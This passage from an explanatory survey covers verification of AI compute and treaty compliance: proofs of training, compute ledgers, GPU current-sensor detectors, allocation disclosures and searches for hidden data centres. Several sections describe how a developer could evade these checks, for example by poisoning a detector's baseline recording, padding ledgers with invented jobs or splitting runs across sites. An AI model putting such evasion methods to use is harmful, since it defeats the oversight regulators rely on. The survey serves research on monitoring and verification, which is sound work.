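Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running a model, and a large run covers trillions of tokens. FlashProve spreads the work of one commitment over millions of requests, but training changes the weights at every step, so a full proof of training would need a new commitment each time. At 39 minutes each, the commitments for a run with as many steps as OPEN-1B's would take six years on one machine.

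Rounding causes another difficulty, because proof systems calculate exactly with whole numbers, while AI chips round after almost every operation. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, earlier systems therefore convert the model to a simpler number format and prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPU performed. That may be acceptable for a single answer, but an audit of training has to establish that particular operations produced particular weights, and those weights depend on the rounding.

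VeriLoRA, the closest existing system to a proof of training, takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning for a 13-billion-parameter model. Nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use.

Baker and colleagues estimate that proving a training run would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. At that rate, the proof for a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

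### A plan to prove samples of a training run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to avoid this cost by proving only randomly chosen parts of the run:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its data, its starting weights and a precise description of one training step. The description stays secret.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step, and network taps hash the traffic between machines.
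3. Once the developer can no longer change the hashes, the auditor picks a step and some of the numbers calculated in it.
4. The developer reruns that step on its own GPUs. It then generates a proof that the chosen numbers match the hashes and follow from the operations in the secret description.

The developer doesn't have to show anyone its weights, data or model design. The taps are essential because the developer produces all the other hashes itself and could otherwise invent consistent records of a computation that never happened.

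For most of the large calculations, the auditor samples 4,605 numbers, and the formula for sampled replay applies again. If 1% of the numbers are wrong, the auditor has a 0.99^4605 chance of missing them all, or about 1 in 10^20. If only one in a million is wrong, the auditor has about a 0.5% chance of finding an error.

Each proof can also include a running total of the FLOPs used and show that the total is still below a declared limit. A developer that exceeded the limit could no longer produce valid proofs for that run. This would work well for enforcing a compute threshold, but it would not cover a separate, undeclared run.

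The estimate of single-digit-percent overhead is for training a model like Llama 3.1 405B on a budget of $100 million:

| Extra work during training | Estimated overhead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Figures for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Expected from better software (a current version adds 1.6–3.3%) |
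| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% | 81 terabytes of storage |
| Total | About 2–10% | |

The figure in the first row may be too low for a large run. Large models often need several chips to share the calculations within a layer, and existing methods of making this repeatable cut the communication speed between chips by 64–89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software for this but have not yet built it. The backward pass of attention is also 23–82% slower in repeatable form, and the slowdown grows with the length of the text.

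The total leaves out the compute needed to generate the proofs, so it isn't directly comparable with Baker and colleagues' figure. A proof for one full training step needs about 2.6 × 10^13 of the small equations. At the speed Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, generating it would take 1,024 GPUs seven hours. Proving 300 full steps would take 2.2 million GPU-hours, over a fifth of the roughly 10 million that training takes. They expect to spend only a fraction of a percent of the training budget on verification, enough for about a dozen such proofs at most. Nearly all the auditor's challenges would therefore have to cover much less than a full step.

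The design applies only to the initial training of dense models in a single data centre. It excludes mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, both of which are common among leading models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months from June 2026, if researchers in several fields make coordinated progress on thirteen open problems:

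| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Proofs | A shortcut for checking large multiplications; fewer equations per operation; a proof of the backward pass |
| Repeatable arithmetic | Attention routines that lose less than 5% of their speed; exact descriptions of how each type of chip rounds |
| Independent evidence | An open tap design for links of 400 gigabits per second; a way to match network traffic with the numbers in the record; a witness for traffic inside each machine; a test that tells hardware errors from tampering |
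| Other kinds of training | Mixture-of-experts models; reinforcement learning; runs across several data centres |
| Software | A converter from ordinary training code to the format that the proof needs |

The schedule depends most on the attention routines, the matching of traffic to the record, and the proof of the backward pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the backward-pass proof the riskiest. Their target is a model with at least a million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. If even that is impossible, they will have to redesign the protocol.

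Hardware errors could also undo some of the secrecy. Chips occasionally get a calculation wrong without reporting a fault, and a run of 10 million GPU-hours may contain 100 to 1,000 such errors. Each looks the same as deliberate tampering. To show that a faulty chip caused a failed proof, an honest developer might have to reveal the records that the proof was meant to keep secret.

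## Finding computing that was never declared

Replay, memorization tests and zero-knowledge proofs all start from a record that the prover supplies. A developer that trains a second model without reporting it supplies no record of that run, so the verifier has no checkpoint to load and no hash to compare. Replaying more of the declared run doesn't help, because the chance of detection after k replays, P = 1 − (1 − q)^k, depends on q, the share of declared segments that are false. If the developer reported the declared run honestly, q is zero and so is P, however large the hidden run is. To find the hidden run, the verifier has to start from the chips and work out whether the declared work accounts for all the computing they did.

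### Four things to establish

Baker and colleagues borrow a distinction from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that a country's declarations are both correct and complete. They add a check that the declared work complied with the rules, and they split completeness into two checks, one for undeclared work in data centres the verifier knows about and one for work in data centres it doesn't.

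| Computing | What the verifier has to establish | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | The prover did the work it described | A false transcript |
| Declared | The work complied with the rules | An accurate record of training on forbidden data |
| Undeclared, at known data centres | The chips did no other large-scale work | A second model trained beside the declared one |
| Undeclared, elsewhere | The prover has no hidden data centre or large scattered collection of chips | A cluster missing from the chip register |

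A prover needs only one way to cheat, so it will choose the one least likely to be caught. Suppose the verifier has a 99% chance of catching a false transcript, a 90% chance of noticing undeclared work at a known site and a 30% chance of finding a hidden site. The prover will build a hidden site, and more replays won't raise the chance of finding it. A prover could also split a forbidden run evenly between a known site and a hidden one. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the limit for each kind of violation at half the overall limit.

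A limit on every training run requires all four of these, but some rules require fewer. To enforce a cap on how many chips a country owns, the verifier only has to look for hidden chips, because it doesn't matter how they are used. To check that a company serves its users the model it advertises, the verifier only has to confirm that the declared work is real.

Baker and colleagues base their accounting on chips because chips are specialized and take up a lot of space. Electricity has many other uses, and anyone can carry data or algorithms on a small drive. The accounting covers only very large projects because a low limit would extend the checks to consumers. For example, a hundred high-end gaming processors have about as much computing power as 33 H100s.

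### A ledger for one data centre

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s and an auditor examines 90 days of work. The chips were available for 10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours. The developer declares one training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOPs, a little below the EU threshold, and says that it spent the rest of the time on users, experiments and downtime. Baker and colleagues convert declared FLOPs into hours like this:

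chip-hours explained = declared FLOPs ÷ (peak FLOPs per hour × utilization)

An H100 can do 3.6 × 10^18 FLOPs an hour at peak speed. At 40% utilization, the declared run accounts for 5.6 million chip-hours. The other figures in this ledger are invented.

| Entry | Million chip-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 21.6 | Number of chips and days |
| Declared training run | −5.6 | Declared FLOPs and assumed utilization |
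| Serving users | −8.0 | Logs of requests |
| Experiments | −4.5 | Job records |
| Idle time, crashes and repairs | −1.5 | Electricity meters and error logs |
| Unexplained | 2.0 | |

The remainder is about 9% of the site's capacity. At 40% utilization, it would be enough for a hidden training run of 2.9 × 10^24 FLOPs, five times the size of Chinchilla's.

That answer depends heavily on the assumed utilization. If the chips ran more efficiently, the declared run took fewer hours, leaving more hours for a hidden run, which could also do more computing in each hour. The next table shows the answer at different utilizations, with the other entries fixed and both runs equally efficient.

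| Assumed utilization | Hours explained by the declared run | Unexplained hours | Largest hidden run (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.4 million | 0.2 million | 2.1 × 10^23 |
| 40% | 5.6 million | 2.0 million | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 4.4 million | 3.2 million | 5.7 × 10^24 |
| 56% | 4.0 million | 3.6 million | 7.3 × 10^24 |

All four utilization values lie within the range that developers have reported for their training runs. Each extra ten percentage points of utilization adds 2.7 × 10^24 FLOPs to the possible hidden run, which at 56% would be almost as large as the declared run. If the developer used the unexplained hours to continue training a secret copy of the declared model, the copy's total would exceed the EU threshold at any utilization above 37%.

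The verifier can narrow the range for the training run by timing some replayed steps, but the other entries in the ledger are just as uncertain. Baker and colleagues put the utilization of AI chips anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. The chip-hours needed to serve users are especially hard to judge, because a chip that handles many requests together processes far more text per hour than one that handles them singly. If the developer needed only half of the 8 million chip-hours it declared for serving users, it could have used the other half for 5.8 × 10^24 FLOPs of undeclared training.

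Experiments are numerous and varied, but the verifier can sample them as it samples segments. Suppose the developer covers 2 million hidden chip-hours with invented jobs among the 12.5 million declared for users and experiments, so that 16% of the declared hours are false. If the verifier picks 18 jobs at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its length, it has a 96% chance of picking at least one invented job. A developer that somewhat overstates the hours of every genuine job is harder to catch, because the verifier then has to time the work as well as confirm that it happened.

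Baker and colleagues advise the verifier to assume a high utilization, so that a prover with unusually good software can't gain spare chip-hours. But this could leave an honest developer with chip-hours it can't explain. If the verifier assumed 56% and the declared run had reached only 32%, about the level of Apertus 70B, the unexplained time would be 3 million chip-hours, or 14% of the site's capacity. The verifier could instead assume the best utilization known for similar work, or give the developer technical help to reach the assumed level.

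Another approach is to estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips use:

total operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

Here P(t) is the power a chip draws at time t, in watts, and e(t) is the number of operations it does per joule. Meters can measure P(t) quite easily, but the efficiency e(t) is much harder to establish because it varies with the number format, the amount of data the chip fetches from memory, its clock speed and its cooling. The same power reading may correspond to different numbers of operations depending on whether the chip was training or answering users. The reading also includes power used for recomputed arithmetic, which doesn't count as training compute.

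Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to a remainder in the ledger, starting with a request for clarification. The verifier could then inspect more jobs at that site, demand more intrusive checks and, in an emergency, have the clusters switched off while it investigates. Baker and colleagues also mention partial penalties for ambiguous cases, because a prover could otherwise build up a serious violation from many small ones, each with a plausible excuse.

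### Measuring the current a chip draws

An external sensor may also show what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU while it was idle, training or running finished models (inference). The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a power cable and measures the current without interrupting it.

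Kimpson treated training as prohibited, and idle time and inference as permitted. The detector learned only from permitted work and flagged anything that didn't fit, so it needed no examples of prohibited work or of attempts to disguise it. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recorded training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When the GPU alternated between declared inference and hidden training, continuous monitoring caught all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

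These are very good results for a sensor that needs no cooperation from the chip, but they come from a single GPU, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. False alarms could also become a burden. At one per 8.8 hours on each chip, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 an hour, although that rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at once, so a verifier might ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips trigger alarms together. That approach would need to be tested on a real cluster.

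The method also relies on an honest recording of permitted work. An incomplete recording is easy to notice because it causes false alarms. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. It is more dangerous if the operator trains a model during the recording, because the detector then learns to accept training and can miss hidden training later without raising any alarm on the declared work. The verifier therefore has to check independently what the chips were doing during the recording, for example by replaying some of the declared inference.

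Kimpson's detector suits a site where the rules forbid all training. In the ledger example, the chips also did a lot of permitted training, and the detector was not designed to distinguish one training run from another. Baker and colleagues suggest predicting the power pattern of each declared job and counting only the hours that match. They leave open whether a prover could finish a job in fewer hours while imitating its usual pattern.

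### Accounts for a whole company

A company with many data centres could publish a ledger for all of them. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that AI companies regularly report how much of their computing goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants companies to start "pacing", or deliberately delaying, the development of more capable AI.

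The auditor has to confirm that the computing it can observe follows the reported allocation, and that the company has no other computing. Lifland argues that nearly every pacing rule depends on this, including rules that don't mention computing. For example, a company that promised to wait three months before its own researchers used a new model could break the promise on chips the auditor doesn't monitor. The same applies to a rule that requires safety monitoring, or approval before a training run.

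Lifland also thinks restricting only the large training runs is a mistake. Researchers could keep improving their methods through small experiments, and when a large run got approval, it would benefit from all the improvements at once. Rivals might also steal the improvements in the meantime. If this is right, the experiments in the ledger matter because of the improvements they produce, as well as because something else could be hidden among them.

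Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how the disclosures could work:

1. The company logs every job with its chip-hours, type of chip, owner and time. For research jobs it also records the code and data, and for inference the model and the number of tokens.
2. It converts the hours on different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs by whether they could make AI more capable, using both AI systems and people to classify them. It also estimates idle time.
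3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

The example shows how a company's allocation might change under pacing. "Capabilities" work includes experiments, data generation and training that could make AI more capable, even if the work also improves safety.

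| Use of computing | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work, including customer traffic that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company would also describe about 30 of the projects it classified as non-capabilities work, picked at random with probability proportional to the computing they used. If a tenth of the computing in that category went into capabilities work, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. Detecting it would depend on how honest the descriptions were and where the company drew the line. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities work precisely. A company could gradually start classifying projects in its own favour, or do some capabilities work on outside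 computing, without anyone deciding to lie.

They consider this basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure. The figure is their estimate, and no audit of a real company has tested it. In a blog post with the same title as the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

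An error of 6% would be tolerable for the 15% cap on capabilities work that they discuss, because a true share of 21% would still be less than a third of the 66% in their example. The same error would be far too large for enforcing a limit on a single training run. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, and 6% of that is about 104,000 chips. At 40% utilization, that many could reach the EU threshold in less than three days and California's in four weeks.

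A developer that rents its chips could also divide a large run into jobs that each look too small to report, possibly with several cloud providers. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist examined the forms this could take and concluded that cloud providers could probably detect it. A regulator would still need a way to combine what different providers know.

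### Looking for hidden data centres

A ledger covers only the chips the verifier knows about. The chip registers described earlier would help with new chips. For chips already in use, the verifier would have to work out where they are and who owns them, which Baker and colleagues expect to be difficult.

Satellite images, including infrared ones, can point inspectors to suspicious buildings, but they are less useful if a developer spreads its training over many small sites. Inspectors could also visit declared data centres during construction to check for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. Suppliers' records and company accounts may reveal purchases that don't fit the declarations. Baker and colleagues treat all of these methods as supplementary because a determined state could get around them.

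It is harder to run a large project without many people, any of whom might report it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. These lists probably omit most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94% with 287 people and 26% with 30. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because the project's leaders would choose loyal staff and watch them.

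Baker and colleagues suggest requiring relevant employees to regularly visit an office the verifier controls. If everyone goes and stays for the same length of time, the employer can't tell from the visits who reported something. An employee could use a supervised computer to read the company's declarations about that employee's work, then tell the verifier whether the declarations are accurate. The company and the verifier would agree in advance on what employees may disclose, to protect the company's technical secrets. Verifiers could also interview staff, and governments could use their intelligence services.

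Such programmes need no new technology, so governments could start them sooner than most of the technical checks. They can also expose false transcripts and tampering with sensors, because those frauds need accomplices too. But nobody knows how well they would work against a small, closely watched team. As AI takes over more of the engineering, a secret project will need fewer people who might report it.

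### Whether to start with inference

This accounting would be simpler if the rules banned all training. The verifier would then only have to establish that the chips were idle or running approved models, as in Kimpson's experiment. Lui's *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (2026) describes growing interest in developing these checks first. The plan *AI 2040*, for example, proposes inference-only verification followed by verified training. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives "only being used for inference and not training" as an example of a claim that verification could make provable.

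The main reason to start with inference is that the technology is closer to ready. Anthropic suggests that proofs like those from its FlashProve prototype could help verify compliance with pacing rules, while comparable proofs for training are still at the design stage. Cankaya also recommends starting there.

A government might also be able to obstruct training without detecting it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes several limits on data centres, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes so that training results are lost before anyone can copy them out, or recomputing the outputs so exactly that less than 0.01% of their capacity remains for hidden messages. The article argues that any one of its limits would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms while still allowing inference. It estimates that governments would need about a year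 to introduce the limits, and that developers would need at least another year to find a way around them, unless AI greatly sped up their research.

Without such tools, a pause on training would be much more expensive. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says that a treaty today would probably require countries to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Inference verification would let the data centres reopen to serve users, and the revenue could make governments and companies more willing to agree.

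Lui doesn't dispute that inference verification is useful, but warns against devoting most of the field's technical and political effort to it. If it is the only method available, governments can verify a ban on training but not a limit on its size. Training verification is technically harder, but it would let governments permit some runs, such as those below an agreed number of FLOPs. A complete ban would also stop training that corrects faults or makes models safer, so some governments that would accept a limit might refuse a ban.

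Distinguishing inference from training is also of limited use, because inference can contribute to training. Baker and colleagues point out that generating synthetic data is inference and may be a growing part of how developers make new models. In reinforcement learning, too, the model generates large amounts of text before each update. A monitored data centre could therefore do much of the work for a new model without running any training steps, while a smaller, hidden cluster performed the updates. To prevent this, the verifier would have to check where the outputs went as well as which model produced them.

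The inference-first timetable is a reason to work on inference and training verification at the same time. If governments need a year to introduce the limits and developers need another to get around them, training verification has to be ready in about two years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept for their zero-knowledge design to take about three years. Replaying training on isolated clusters might be possible sooner, but that design is still a draft. If researchers finish inference verification before starting on training verification, the limits could fail before a replacement is ready.
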